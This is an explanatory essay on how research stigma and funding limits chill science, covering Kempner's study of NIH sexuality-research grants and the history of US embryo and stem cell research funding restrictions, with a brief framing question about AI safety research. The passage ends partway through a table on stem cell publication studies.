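# Chilling effects of research stigma: embryo research limits, the gain-of-function pause, and what they suggest for AI safety work

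## What a chilling effect on research is and how it is measured

A chilling effect on research occurs when scientists avoid or change lawful, fundable work because they or their institutions fear the consequences. It usually follows a public controversy in which politicians, activists or journalists attack a line of study. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of biomedical research and depends on Congress for its money. There is less evidence than the popularity of the phrase suggests, because research that nobody did leaves few traces.

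Stigma is social or political disapproval of a kind of research and the people who do it, whether or not a rule forbids the research. In a small example from 2026, NIH required a text review to find a grant "clean" before it released any money. Jenna Norton, an NIH employee, objected that the word made grants mentioning "minority" or "gender" sound dirty (Government Executive, 2026).

A direct effect occurs when a rule or a funder stops research. In 2025, NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants, according to a *Nature* figure cited in *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026). If a project ended because it lost that money, that was a direct effect, even if its staff were also afraid. A chilling effect is the additional loss of research caused by fear. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008),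 the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed a researcher whose team had received reviewers' comments on a grant proposal and needed only to revise and resubmit it. The team held it back instead, largely because they sensed a view that work on men who have sex with men did not deserve funding.

Research can also continue through displacement or relabelling. Displacement means that it moves to another funder, institution or country. One of Kempner's respondents, for example, left the United States to continue the research. Relabelling means describing the same research in words less likely to attract attention. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", another respondent explained. Relabelling can be hard to distinguish from a chilling effect, because changing the words sometimes changes the project. One researcher admitted to Kempner that some of the rewording advice from NIH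 staff had done this.

These distinctions matter for AI because of a similar question. If respectable scientists came to avoid any association with superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, would the disapproval also deter AI safety research? Such research covers alignment (making AI systems pursue intended goals), interpretability (reading what happens inside a model) and evaluation (testing for dangerous abilities or conduct). Some of it needs frontier access, meaning the ability to study the most capable current models, from querying them to inspecting their weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or training them further. Researchers who do this work therefore handle the same systems as the people whose ambitions attract the stigma. Biology offers two longer records of what can happen to researchers in that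 position: the limits on federal money for human embryo research, among them the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, and the US government's 2014 pause on funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a biological agent a new or enhanced property. In both cases, funding stopped as disapproval spread, so it is hard to separate their effects, though an episode from 2003 comes closer to doing so.

### Grants that Congress attacked and NIH kept

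In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed to defund five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. "Who thinks up this stuff?" he asked. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. In October several Republican members asked the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of those five grants and five others. The next day a committee staffer mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, most of them working on sexual behaviour, drug use and other topics related to HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later claimed to have written the list.

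The Republicans apologised and asked NIH to ignore the list, but Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on it. In January 2004 he defended the research to Congress, and all the grants kept their funding.

This case is valuable because few others come as close to stigma without restriction. NIH took nothing away from these researchers, so a change in their later work cannot be a direct effect of losing a grant. Stigma and restriction were not fully separate, though. Toomey had come within two votes of a real cut, and a researcher could reasonably fear that the next attempt would pass. Some related work was also restricted. In the same year, the US Agency for International Development introduced a pledge that stopped federally funded HIV researchers from collaborating with organisations thought to assist sex workers.

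Between October 2005 and June 2006, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers for about an hour each, including eight of the ten whose grants members of Congress had singled out. She used the interviews to write a survey and sent it to all 162 people involved in the controversy. By October 2006, 82 had completed it. Their answers about what they did after the controversy are below.

| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 respondents |
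|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later NIH titles and abstracts | 51% |
| Went beyond wording | 24% |
| – reframed studies in politically safer ways | 7% |
| – dropped studies or did not renew them | 17% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside NIH | 25% |
| Changed job, career or country | 4 people |

Kempner's abstract describes the 24% as a quarter of researchers "eliminating entire topics", a stronger claim than her own breakdown supports. Some of them had only altered a study. One sexuality researcher stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to sexual health within monogamous heterosexual marriage. The better figure for research lost outright is 17%, though it includes cases where an administrator judged that a study had become politically unviable. Of the four researchers who changed their careers, two took research jobs with guaranteed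 salaries, one moved abroad and one left academic research.

About 10% of the researchers reported pride at finding their names on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Kempner describes a group of about 10% as more committed than before to finishing the work and spreading its results, though these researchers also reworded their applications to seem less controversial.

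More than half of the respondents said they felt nervous, fearful or even "paranoid" about the political climate, and 71% agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, but only 34% thought that their own chances of NIH money had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that they trusted their precautions and expected to stay fundable if they used the right words and left the right things out. All but eight had already applied to NIH again. Displacement requires another funder that can afford the work, and interviewees told Kempner that only federal grants could pay for studies of the size they wanted. This probably explains why so little of the work moved elsewhere.

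### Why counting words goes wrong

The obvious check on what researchers say about themselves is to count grants. Half of these researchers, though, had taken out the very words that a person counting would look for. They had done it on purpose. Most assumed that the coalition had built its list by keyword search in NIH's public grant database, and some said that NIH project officers often recommended the deletions. NIH denied this. Its acting director, Raynard Kington, said that the agency had not encouraged anyone to change their wording and that its support for research on AIDS, sex and drugs had not changed, according to Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?*

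A calculation from Kempner's percentages shows how far a keyword search could mislead. Suppose 100 researchers each hold one grant on a sensitive subject and would normally each win another. Fifty-one learn to avoid the sensitive words in new titles and abstracts, and 17 drop the study. If all 17 are among the 51, a search for the old words finds 49 grants, an apparent loss of 51%. If the two groups do not overlap, the search finds 32 grants, an apparent loss of 68%. In both cases 83 researchers are still doing the work, so the true loss is 17%.

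The example is crude, because a researcher may delete one telltale word and leave another, or drop a study but keep working on the subject. Even so, relabelling predictably makes a chilling effect on topics look much bigger than it is.

In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) found the same failure in NIH's official statistics. NIH reports its spending in more than 300 categories, and software assigns them based on each award's text. In March 2025 NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" (wording about diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from awards that did not support such activities. Xie and colleagues followed projects that were still receiving NIH money and had carried the label for racial and ethnic minority health research the year before. The label remained on 773 of the 778 projects whose public summary stayed the same, but on only 44 of the 281 whose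 summary no longer named a racial or ethnic population.

To see whether the research itself had changed, reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named such a population. In 20, only the wording had changed. In 49, the edit had altered an aim or another element of the study concerning that population, and one summary was entirely new. Much of what looks like relabelling may therefore go beyond wording, but a rewritten aim does not prove that the clinical work changed, and trial registers still listed active studies of the same population for a few of the projects. The 2025 edits also differ from those of 2003 in that NIH required them as a condition of releasing funds, whereas Kempner's researchers made theirs out of worry.

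Word counts are still the quickest evidence after a new controversy. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a study of newly awarded NIH grants in which diversity language became a quarter less frequent between January 2024 and June 2025. The decline could reflect abandoned studies, required edits or researchers choosing safer synonyms, and the count alone cannot show how much each contributed.

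### The research that would have happened

Kempner's survey avoids the problem with keywords by asking researchers directly, but it has other weaknesses. Respondents were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier, after other grants had begun and ended. Kempner counted a silence as self-censorship only when the researcher blamed the controversy for it, so the survey relies on respondents' own judgement of the cause. She says the study cannot demonstrate causation.

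Of the 82 people who answered, 14 (17%) had dropped a study, but another 80 did not answer. The share for all 162 would be about 9% if none of those 80 had dropped a study and 58% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true figure can't be determined from the replies. Kempner expects bias in both directions, because three people refused to take part for fear of a subpoena for the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic about the project. Her sample also contains only scientists who had already won NIH grants, so it would miss a graduate student who read about the list in 2003 and chose a less controversial subject.

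The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Scientists often drop proposals. Kington put NIH's approval rate at about one in five, and Kempner agreed, in comments to Scientific American, that researchers have always adjusted their priorities to suit what they think NIH wants. Without a matched group of researchers who were not on the list, we cannot tell how many of the 14 would have dropped a study anyway.

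Every attempt to measure a chilling effect faces the counterfactual problem. The effect is the research that would have happened without the stigma, minus the research that did happen under any name and in any place, minus whatever a rule or funder stopped directly. With effort, researchers can count the work that happened and the work that a rule or funder stopped, but whatever method they use, they can only guess at what would have happened without the stigma.

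One way to measure a chilling effect is to ask scientists what they avoid. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) drew on interviews with 41 academics in fields from microbiology to sociology, most of them recorded before the 2003 list became known. The constraint they mentioned most often was the mere anticipation of sanction. They had learned what to avoid from stories about colleagues who had got into trouble. CBS News, reporting on an earlier paper from the same interviews, noted that half of the scientists felt constrained by formal limits and even more by unspoken rules. However, scientists can only report ideas that they had and put aside, and those in a field under long suspicion may stop having such ideas.

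A second way to estimate what researchers would have done without the stigma is to look at other countries. A drug and alcohol researcher told Kempner and colleagues that studies of controlled drinking for alcoholics were common abroad but had almost disappeared in the United States, after people who tried them met bad publicity and lost funding. If American researchers would otherwise have done as many of these studies as researchers abroad, the difference is the chilling effect. But countries also differ in other ways, and in this example some studies were lost because one state withdrew its funding, rather than because researchers were deterred.

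Ithaka S+R, a non-profit research group, has since put a similar question to academics across the disciplines in a far larger survey. It collected 4,003 usable replies between September and November 2025, and Ruediger and colleagues published the findings on research agendas in April 2026. Twenty per cent of respondents said they had avoided certain research topics within the past five years because of changes in state law or policy. The figure was 29% in the 21 states with laws limiting how universities may teach subjects such as race and gender identity. Those laws mainly target teaching, so much of the avoidance in research seems to go beyond what they require.

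The differences between disciplines fit that reading. After adjustment for race and gender, education researchers had a little over twice the odds of reporting avoidance compared with social scientists, and mathematicians had less than half. In 2025, 4% of respondents moved to or applied for an academic post in another country because of restrictions on their research.

The 20% figure is uncertain. Ithaka S+R bought a list of 225,663 addresses and reports a response rate of 2.98%, but the usable replies come to about 1.8% of the addresses. People angry about these laws had more reason than most to answer. The question did not cover which topics people had avoided, or whether a topic meant a side project or a career's work. The difference between states with and without such laws is more informative than the 20%, but academics in states such as Texas and Massachusetts already differed before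 the laws existed.

Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, come closer to a proper counterfactual. They studied the response to a list of words, including "women" and "climate crisis", that federal agencies reportedly began using in early 2025 to screen grants. They collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post these papers before journal review, so the dates are close to the time of writing. For each paper, they recorded whether the abstract used a flagged word in the context of gender, race or the environment. They then took the change at US universities that depend heavily on federal research money and subtracted the change at those that depend on it less, which removes any shift that affected economics as a whole.

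The share of papers with such words fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the dependent universities. Across the whole sample, about 11% of papers contained them. The result was borderline significant (p = 0.052), but a simpler before-and-after comparison gave a drop of 2.7 points (p = 0.025). When the comparison used each author's own university instead of the paper's team, the estimate shrank to 1.2 points and could have been due to chance.

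The study is useful here because Rohner and colleagues tried to separate the effect of fear from the effect of funding. Only about 18% of the US papers acknowledged any federal funding, and the drop persisted after those papers were removed from the sample. The word list did not formally apply to working papers without a federal grant, so the researchers favour self-censorship as the explanation, though they allow that pressure from university administrators could have contributed.

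They also tested for relabelling, in which authors keep a subject but change the vocabulary. About half of the decline came from papers whose central question concerned gender, race or the environment. This suggests that some researchers moved away from those topics, although the estimate for these papers is too imprecise to support that conclusion on its own. Within the United States, papers from the dependent universities used the listed environmental words less often but covered the environment about as much as before, as one would expect from relabelling.

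A comparison group works only if the controversy doesn't affect it. Relative to British papers, those from the less dependent American universities showed no change in their use of flagged words, which suggests they were a suitable comparison group for that measure. But at both the heavily dependent and the less dependent American universities, the share of papers on environmental topics, measured without the word list, fell by about three percentage points relative to British papers. If fear caused that fall, a comparison made only within the United States would have missed it.

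## Embryo research without federal money, 1974–2001

Federal limits on embryo research grew out of a dispute over fetal research. In 1974, after press reports that NIH was supporting experiments on fetuses, Congress suspended research on living fetuses before or after an abortion, unless the research aimed to save the fetus. The suspension was to last until a new national commission gave its advice. Robert Cook-Deegan recounts this history in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, which he wrote in 1997 for President Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission.

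The 1974 commission did not deal with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. In response, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), NIH's parent department, ruled that from 8 August 1975 it could not fund any project involving human IVF until an ethics board had reviewed the proposal and advised whether it was ethically acceptable. But HEW did not appoint a board until September 1977, so it could fund no such research for two years.

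Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported in 1979 that without federal money American experiments had "virtually ceased". There had been few to begin with. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) lists eight scientific reports of successful human IVF since 1970, only one of them American. Pierre Soupart of Vanderbilt University and a colleague had published that report in 1974, before the rule existed.

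Soupart is also the clearest case of a scientist who lost a grant because of the rule. *Politics and Policies Guiding Human Embryo Research in the United States* (Matthews and Yang, 2019) describes his 1977 proposal to NIH as the first for federally funded work on human embryos. It passed scientific review and went to the board, which agreed in May 1978 to consider it. That summer Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England, and HEW's secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the board to examine the whole field. The board held 11 public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and statements.

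On 4 May 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board unanimously found that HEW could ethically support IVF research under certain conditions. Donors of eggs and sperm had to consent, the research had to aim mainly at making IVF safe and effective, and no embryo could be kept in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Scientists and governments in many countries later adopted the 14-day limit, though no US federal statute contains it. The board expected clinics to offer IVF soon, "sometimes without benefit of research design or experimental controls", and thought federal involvement might help settle questions of safety. It declined to advise how much, if anything, HEW should spend, and it sent Soupart's application back to NIH for another check.

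### A rule that needed a missing board

No secretary ever accepted the board's recommendations, and Soupart's project never received federal money. Congress had created a presidential commission on medical ethics in 1978, and *Reconstructing Embryos*, a legal comment on the later restrictions, reports that Congress considered the board redundant. The board's budget went to the new commission, which could write reports but not review individual research proposals. According to the Guttmacher Institute's history of the policy, the board closed in 1980 without approving any applications.

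The 1975 rule was still in force, so an administration could now keep federal money out of IVF research by leaving the board unappointed, without going to Congress. The Reagan and Bush administrations, which governed from 1981 to 1993, opposed abortion, and Hoke's *New Funds Possible For Embryo Research* links the stoppage to that position. One of Reagan's health secretaries, Otis Bowen, decided to appoint a new board but left office just before signing its charter. Ted Weiss, a Democratic congressman who led an inquiry into the matter in 1989, called the arrangement a "Catch-22". Cook-Deegan objects to the usual term, "de facto moratorium", because a moratorium is supposed to end, and he considers this a ban.

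The stoppage ended on 10 June 1993, when the NIH Revitalization Act gave NIH authority to fund human embryo research (Irene Stith-Coleman, *Human Embryo Research*, a 1998 briefing for Congress). Histories date its start to 1975, 1979 or 1980 because a board existed for part of that time. The board approved nothing, so the rule kept federal money out of IVF research for almost 18 years.

Nearly all of this was a direct effect, because a rule blocked federal funding. There may also have been a chilling effect in cases the rule did not clearly cover. The rule applied to IVF, and the separate restrictions on fetal research applied only after an embryo had implanted in the womb. Cook-Deegan points out that a scientist could therefore have argued for federal money to study an embryo that someone else had created privately. Nobody tested the argument. Perhaps NIH's lawyers would have rejected it,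 or perhaps no one wanted to be the one to try.

### Fertility medicine in private clinics

IVF itself spread quickly. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981 in Norfolk, Virginia, and by early 1998 the country had more than 300 IVF clinics. Most American embryo research took place in these clinics, with private money.

Several of the doctors who started this work described it in The Hospitalist's *Early days of IVF marked by competition, innovation*. Richard Marrs set up his first laboratory at the University of Southern California in a storage closet, with an incubator and a microscope, and asked patients for research donations instead of payment. He spent his holiday learning the technique at two rival clinics in Melbourne. After its first success, his team had 4,000 women on its waiting list. By the mid-1990s most of the early practitioners had left universities for private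 practice. James Toner, who made IVF his career, said they weren't going to get government money and could move faster outside universities.

This move also took them away from federal oversight. The federal rules on research with human subjects applied to institutions that received federal research money, so a university had to have an ethics committee review even its privately funded studies, while a clinic funded by patients' fees did not. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the funding stoppage had removed the government's "most direct line of authority" over embryo research and infertility treatment. Matthews and Yang add that some private results never appeared in scientific journals, which makes it hard to know whether the work met the usual standards of consent.

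The doctors' own accounts suggest that the lack of federal money left IVF less well studied in some respects. In the early 1980s nobody knew whether IVF or the drugs that stimulate the ovaries would cause birth defects. NIH refused to pay for a study of outcomes, so Marrs and Alan DeCherney, who ran Yale's programme, set up a registry with money from a manufacturer of one of the drugs. Its first results showed no increase in birth defects, but larger studies have since found a small but significant one. The registry may have had too few babies to detect it, and a company with a product to protect was a poor choice of sole funder. Randomised trials were also rare, partly because patients paying for their own treatment were reluctant to take part.

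According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lack of Infertility Study Funds Hit* (1989), Weiss's inquiry blamed the lack of research for IVF's low success rate, with only 6% of first procedures leading to a birth. Florence Haseltine, who directed NIH's population research centre, told the Los Angeles Times that scientists would submit about 100 IVF-related proposals a year if NIH could fund them. If NIH had rejected 70% of them, its overall rate according to Mother Jones' *Regulating the Researchers* (1998), it would have funded about 30 projects a year, or roughly 400 between the board's closure and 1993. This is an upper estimate of the research lost, because Haseltine wanted the rule changed and clinics did some of the same work without NIH.

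Some evidence suggests that the absence of federal money did not make American IVF much worse. In figures published in 1993, 14% of American treatment cycles led to a live birth, compared with 12.5% in England. American doctors also improved the treatment substantially. In the first decade, they collected eggs by surgery through the navel. A team in Fairfax, Virginia, began using a needle guided by ultrasound instead, although colleagues warned that this was dangerous. By the end of the 1980s, a better ultrasound probe had made surgery unnecessary for most patients.

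The comparison with England is weaker than it looks because success rates depend on which patients a clinic accepts and how many embryos it transfers. American clinics could also copy what foreign researchers had learned, as Marrs did in Melbourne, so American birth rates might not reflect the research that America failed to do. Britain did not always fund this research publicly either. Its Medical Research Council had turned down the team behind Louise Brown's birth, and the team finished the work with private money. The evidence fits fairly well with a narrower claim, that private clinics had good reason to make IVF work better and did so, while questions that brought in no patients, such as long-term safety and the basic biology of the embryo, probably received less attention than NIH would have given them.

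### The moral case for the limits

Many supporters of the limits wanted to prevent the research whose absence has so far been treated as a loss. They believed that a human embryo is a human being from fertilisation and has the moral status of a person. They also held that a person may not be used merely as a means to help others, so no medical benefit, however large, could justify an experiment that destroyed an embryo. Some of them would allow research if the embryo itself stood to benefit.

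Paul Ramsey, a Princeton professor of religion, had argued against IVF in a leading medical journal in 1972. In his testimony to the ethics board, which Americans United for Life republished as *On In Vitro Fertilization* (2021), he went beyond laboratory research and argued that American medical and public policy should not allow IVF and embryo transfer at all, "not now, not ever". More safety studies could not have answered that objection. He and the biologist and philosopher Leon Kass also worried about what the techniques would lead to.

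Supporters of the limits also denied that their view was only religious. Five members of the House committee that published Weiss's findings dissented, writing that many people saw strong scientific and philosophical reasons to believe that life begins at conception. "Respect for human life means having respect for frozen embryos," they argued, and asked whether those embryos had rights that the law should protect. They also doubted that infertility deserved public money ahead of AIDS.

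Another argument concerned the public's role in funding the research. The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding*, a history of the policy by critics of embryo research, starts from the principle that nobody has a right to federal money and that Congress may rightly consider morality when it spends. Someone who holds this view can object to paying for research they think gravely wrong without believing that the law should forbid it when it is privately funded.

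The two arguments lead to different judgements of what happened after 1980. For someone concerned about public complicity, it was enough to keep federal money out, even if private clinics did the same research. Someone who wanted to protect embryos would see the move to private clinics as a failure. Christopher Smith, a Republican congressman, told Weiss's committee that tens of thousands of embryos were "being poured down the drain like so much garbage". He was describing fertility treatment in the ninth year after the board closed, and limits on research funding had done nothing to stop it.

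### The 1994 panel and the Dickey–Wicker Amendment

NIH was slow to use the authority Congress gave it in 1993. That October, reports that researchers at George Washington University had "cloned" a human embryo caused a public outcry. In early 1994, NIH appointed a Human Embryo Research Panel of 19 scientists, ethicists, lawyers and others to advise on what it should fund.

The panel reported on 27 September 1994. It thought an early embryo deserved serious moral consideration but did not have the status of a child, because it cannot feel and so many embryos die naturally. The research could help infertile couples and families with genetic diseases, and if the government stayed out, it would continue privately without consistent scrutiny. For anyone who already regarded the embryo as a person, the natural death rate was irrelevant, since a high risk of dying does not make killing acceptable.

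The panel recommended federal money for some studies of embryos left over from fertility treatment, with the donors' consent. It would also have allowed scientists to fertilise eggs specifically for research, but only if they could not otherwise validate a study or if its potential value was outstanding. It marked some proposals for further review, including deriving stem cells from embryos created for that purpose, and advised against funding others, such as transferring a cloned embryo to a woman's uterus.

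On 2 December an advisory committee to the NIH director accepted the report by nine votes to none. Within hours President Clinton ordered NIH not to pay for "the creation of human embryos for research purposes". The order came more than nine weeks after the panel's report, not just hours after it as The New Atlantis states, and the Republicans won control of Congress in between. According to Hoke's *President's Action On Embryos Drawing Fire From Scientists*, many scientists saw the order as an attempt to appease the new majority.

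Clinton's order left NIH free to fund research on leftover embryos, and the agency began to write guidelines for it. It was still preparing them in January 1996, more than two and a half years after the 1993 Act. No statute prevented NIH from funding such research in that period, so the delay looks more like a chilling effect than anything else in this history. Cook-Deegan says NIH approached the subject with "understandable trepidation". But the agency also had a policy to write, and nobody can say how long a less controversial one would have taken.

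Congress then blocked federal funding for embryo research with a rider, a clause added to a spending bill. Two Republican representatives, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, wrote the rider, and the House Appropriations Committee approved it in 1995. The House never voted on it separately. Kearl notes in *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996* that the bill came up soon after two government shutdowns, when lawmakers badly needed to pass a budget. It became law on 26 January 1996.

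The Dickey–Wicker Amendment bars the use of the bill's money for "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes". It also bars funding research in which scientists destroy or discard embryos, or knowingly expose them to a greater risk of harm than federal rules allow for a fetus in the womb. If a study does not aim to help the fetus, those rules permit only minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine examination. The amendment defines an embryo as an organism derived from human eggs or sperm "by fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means". Clinton's order had not covered parthenogenesis, the development of an egg without sperm.

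| Kind of research | Federal money after Clinton's order, December 1994 | Federal money after the amendment, January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating embryos for research | Barred | Barred |
| Destroying embryos left over from fertility treatment | Not barred | Barred |
| Creating or destroying embryos that develop from an egg without sperm | Not barred | Barred |
| Exposing an existing embryo to no more than minimal risk | Not barred | Not barred |

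The amendment does not make any experiment a crime. Private companies, charities and states may still pay for embryo research wherever state law permits it, and the text sets no limit on how long a scientist may keep an embryo alive. Dickey's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that private companies had done such work for years and that the aim was to stop NIH from joining them. The amendment is stricter than the 1975 rule in one way, because it lets no board approve an exception.

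The amendment is part of an annual spending law, so it expires unless Congress renews it. To end it, opponents have to remove it from a bill that the government needs, and they have little to gain by trying. An attempt to strike it out failed in July 1996. John Eppig, a scientist at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, told The Scientist's *Notebook* that year that no politician would win votes by promising to lift the ban, because the benefits of the research were hard to explain to the public. Congress has renewed the amendment every year since, so for researchers it has in effect been permanent, though Congress can change the wording each year. In 1997, the year scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep, Congress extended the definition to organisms made from ordinary body cells.

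### Thomson's cells and the Rabb memo

The amendment also made privately funded research more expensive. In February 1997 John Callahan, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), HEW's successor, reminded every institution with NIH grants that NIH had made no awards for the barred work and that investigators could not use NIH resources for it (Callahan 1997). At a university, federal grants pay for microscopes and incubators that several laboratories share, and they help maintain buildings. Matthews and Yang explain that a scientist who wanted to study embryos therefore needed a separate laboratory with its own equipment and supplies, none of it paid for by the government.

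In November 1998, James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues, working with private money, announced that they had grown the first human embryonic stem cell lines, self-renewing cultures of cells that can become any cell type in the body. They took the cells from embryos five or six days old, which destroyed the embryos. Scientists hoped to use such cells to study early development and eventually to replace damaged tissue. Another privately funded group announced stem cells the same year. The funding restriction did not stop this line of research, though federal money might have brought the discovery sooner.

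NIH could not have paid Thomson to make the cells, but the announcements raised the question of whether it could pay other scientists to study them. Saul reported at the time that the NIH director, Harold Varmus, had asked for a legal opinion. Harriet Rabb, the chief lawyer at HHS, answered in January 1999.

Rabb's argument depended on the amendment's definition, which required an embryo to be an "organism". She reasoned that a stem cell is not an organism, because scientists understand an organism to be a whole body. A culture of stem cells was therefore not an embryo, and a scientist who experimented on it destroyed no embryo. The embryo had been destroyed earlier, when another laboratory derived the cells without federal money. Under her interpretation, NIH could fund research using the cells but not their derivation.

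People on both sides disliked this distinction. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which favoured the research, argued in September 1999 that it rested on a "mistaken notion" that derivation and use "can be neatly separated". The commission warned that the distinction would exclude scientists who depended on federal grants from some of the work, and that science would suffer. It wanted Congress to let NIH fund both steps, using embryos left over from fertility treatment. Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee also thought the two steps belonged together, but drew the opposite conclusion. In the National Catholic Register article *Agency Seen Trying to Rewrite Rules on Embryos*, he said that NIH was rewriting the rules to evade the ban and that this further devalued human life.

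Both complaints have some merit. A federal grant to study stem cells increases the demand for them, and someone must destroy embryos to make new lines. But Rabb had been asked what the statute prohibited, and Congress had referred only to research "in which" embryos are destroyed, not to research that relies on their earlier destruction.

NIH put her distinction into practice in guidelines that took effect on 25 August 2000. Federally funded scientists could use stem cells only if they came from frozen embryos that fertility patients no longer needed and had donated without payment. NIH accepted applications but made no grants before Clinton left office. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed.

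## The stem cell line policy and its measured effects, 2001–2009

In a speech on 9 August 2001, Bush announced that NIH could pay for research on human embryonic stem cell lines derived before that day, but not on any line derived later. The embryos used to create the existing lines were already dead, so research on the cells could not harm them, and the fixed date meant that nobody would destroy another embryo in the hope of federal money. The New Atlantis reports that Leon Kass, who had worried in the 1970s about where IVF would lead, spoke with Bush that July. Kass told him that the government would not be complicit in destroying the embryos if it paid only for research on existing lines and Bush also reaffirmed the dignity of human life.

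In the speech, Bush said that more than 60 such lines existed, but little more than a third of that number became available to scientists. Owen-Smith and McCormick's *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006) reports that 18 of the lines NIH listed as approved and available, or 82%, had appeared in published research, which implies a total of 22. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) reports that mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, so few were suitable for developing treatments.

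Before the rule, NIH had never funded research on human embryonic stem cells, and by 2005 it was spending about $24 million a year on it. But the rule was stricter than the guidelines NIH had issued in 2000, which set no cut-off date and which scientists had expected Bush's policy to resemble. Congress twice passed a bill that would have removed the rule's cut-off date, and Bush vetoed it in July 2006 and June 2007.

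Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money. As before 2001, anyone who also held a federal grant needed a separate laboratory for this, and several Harvard professors kept one. Federal money paid for 63% of American academic research and development, so few university scientists could avoid this requirement. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who studied how embryonic stem cells turn into brain cells, said the work took time and resources away from other things. "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field," he said. Gage doesn't seem to have been afraid of anything. The policy allowed his research but made it more expensive, so he did less of it.

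### The American shortfall

Furman and colleagues used RNA interference, a method of switching off individual genes, to estimate what American scientists would have published without the policy. American scientists had pioneered both RNA interference and human embryonic stem cell research in 1998, and biologists considered the two fields about equally important, but RNA interference was not politically controversial. The fields also use different techniques, so a laboratory that gave up on embryonic stem cells could not easily move into RNA interference and distort the comparison.

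"Growing Stem Cells," a 2012 paper by Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, started with 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from an NIH report of June 2001, and 51 on RNA interference. It then counted the papers that cited either group each year up to 2007, and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. If American stem cell papers fell behind foreign ones by more than American RNA interference papers did, it attributed the difference to the policy.

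By this measure, American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002–2003 and 29% below it in 2004–2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. At the 25 leading research universities, output fell by about 33% on average and had almost fully recovered by the end of the period, while at other American institutions it fell by about 46% and recovered only in part. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then kept pace.

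The funding rule does not easily explain the 2001 figure. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year from start to publication, so few papers from 2001 could reflect a rule announced that August. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty around the 2000 election, after which the new administration put a hold on the stem cell proposals NIH had invited. But NIH had awarded no grants for this work, so no scientist lost one. If the drop was real, American scientists were holding back because they expected no funding, which is closer to a chilling effect than a direct one. Work on some papers published early in 2001 must also have begun before the election was decided, so part of the drop may come from the method.

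RNA interference may be a poor comparison. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, object that it needs only common laboratory skills, whereas embryonic stem cells are scarce and hard to keep alive. If well-equipped American laboratories took up the easier method unusually fast, the comparison would overstate their shortfall in stem cell research. Furman and colleagues got similar results when they replaced RNA interference with papers that had appeared next to the founding stem cell papers in the same journals. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells instead, American work on human embryonic cells was significantly behind only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust that comparison because scientists who gave up on human embryonic cells often moved to adult or animal ones.

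A paper can also cite the stem cell literature without using stem cells. Owen-Smith and McCormick found 1,392 research articles on human embryonic stem cells up to 2004, but the scientists had used or derived the cells in only 132. Citations could also mislead if American authors had stopped citing controversial papers to avoid funders' attention. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that their method would then be less applicable. Relabelling causes the same problem for keyword searches.

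### Counts that found no decline

In *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, Levine (2008) found an American shortfall with a simpler method. He took all the research articles up to 2006 that cited Thomson's 1998 paper and assigned each to the country of its corresponding author. Americans had written 36% of them, compared with 47% of those citing the first paper on RNA interference and 46% of those citing 50 other leading biology papers from 1998. If other countries had published the same amount, Americans would have needed about 606 papers to reach 46%, but they published 400, about a third fewer. This is close to Furman and colleagues' overall estimate of 35–40%, though both studies count citations and so share the same weakness.

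Three other groups concluded that American research had remained strong. Löser and colleagues inspected papers by hand and kept only those in which scientists had experimented with the cells. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, searched by keyword and had three stem cell researchers check the list. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, picked out 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from a database of almost 80,000 on all types of stem cells.

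| Study | Papers counted | American share | American share of RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | 1,112 citing Thomson's paper, 1998–2006 | 36% | 47% |
| Löser and colleagues | 449 using the cells, 2002–2006 | 41.2% | Not compared |
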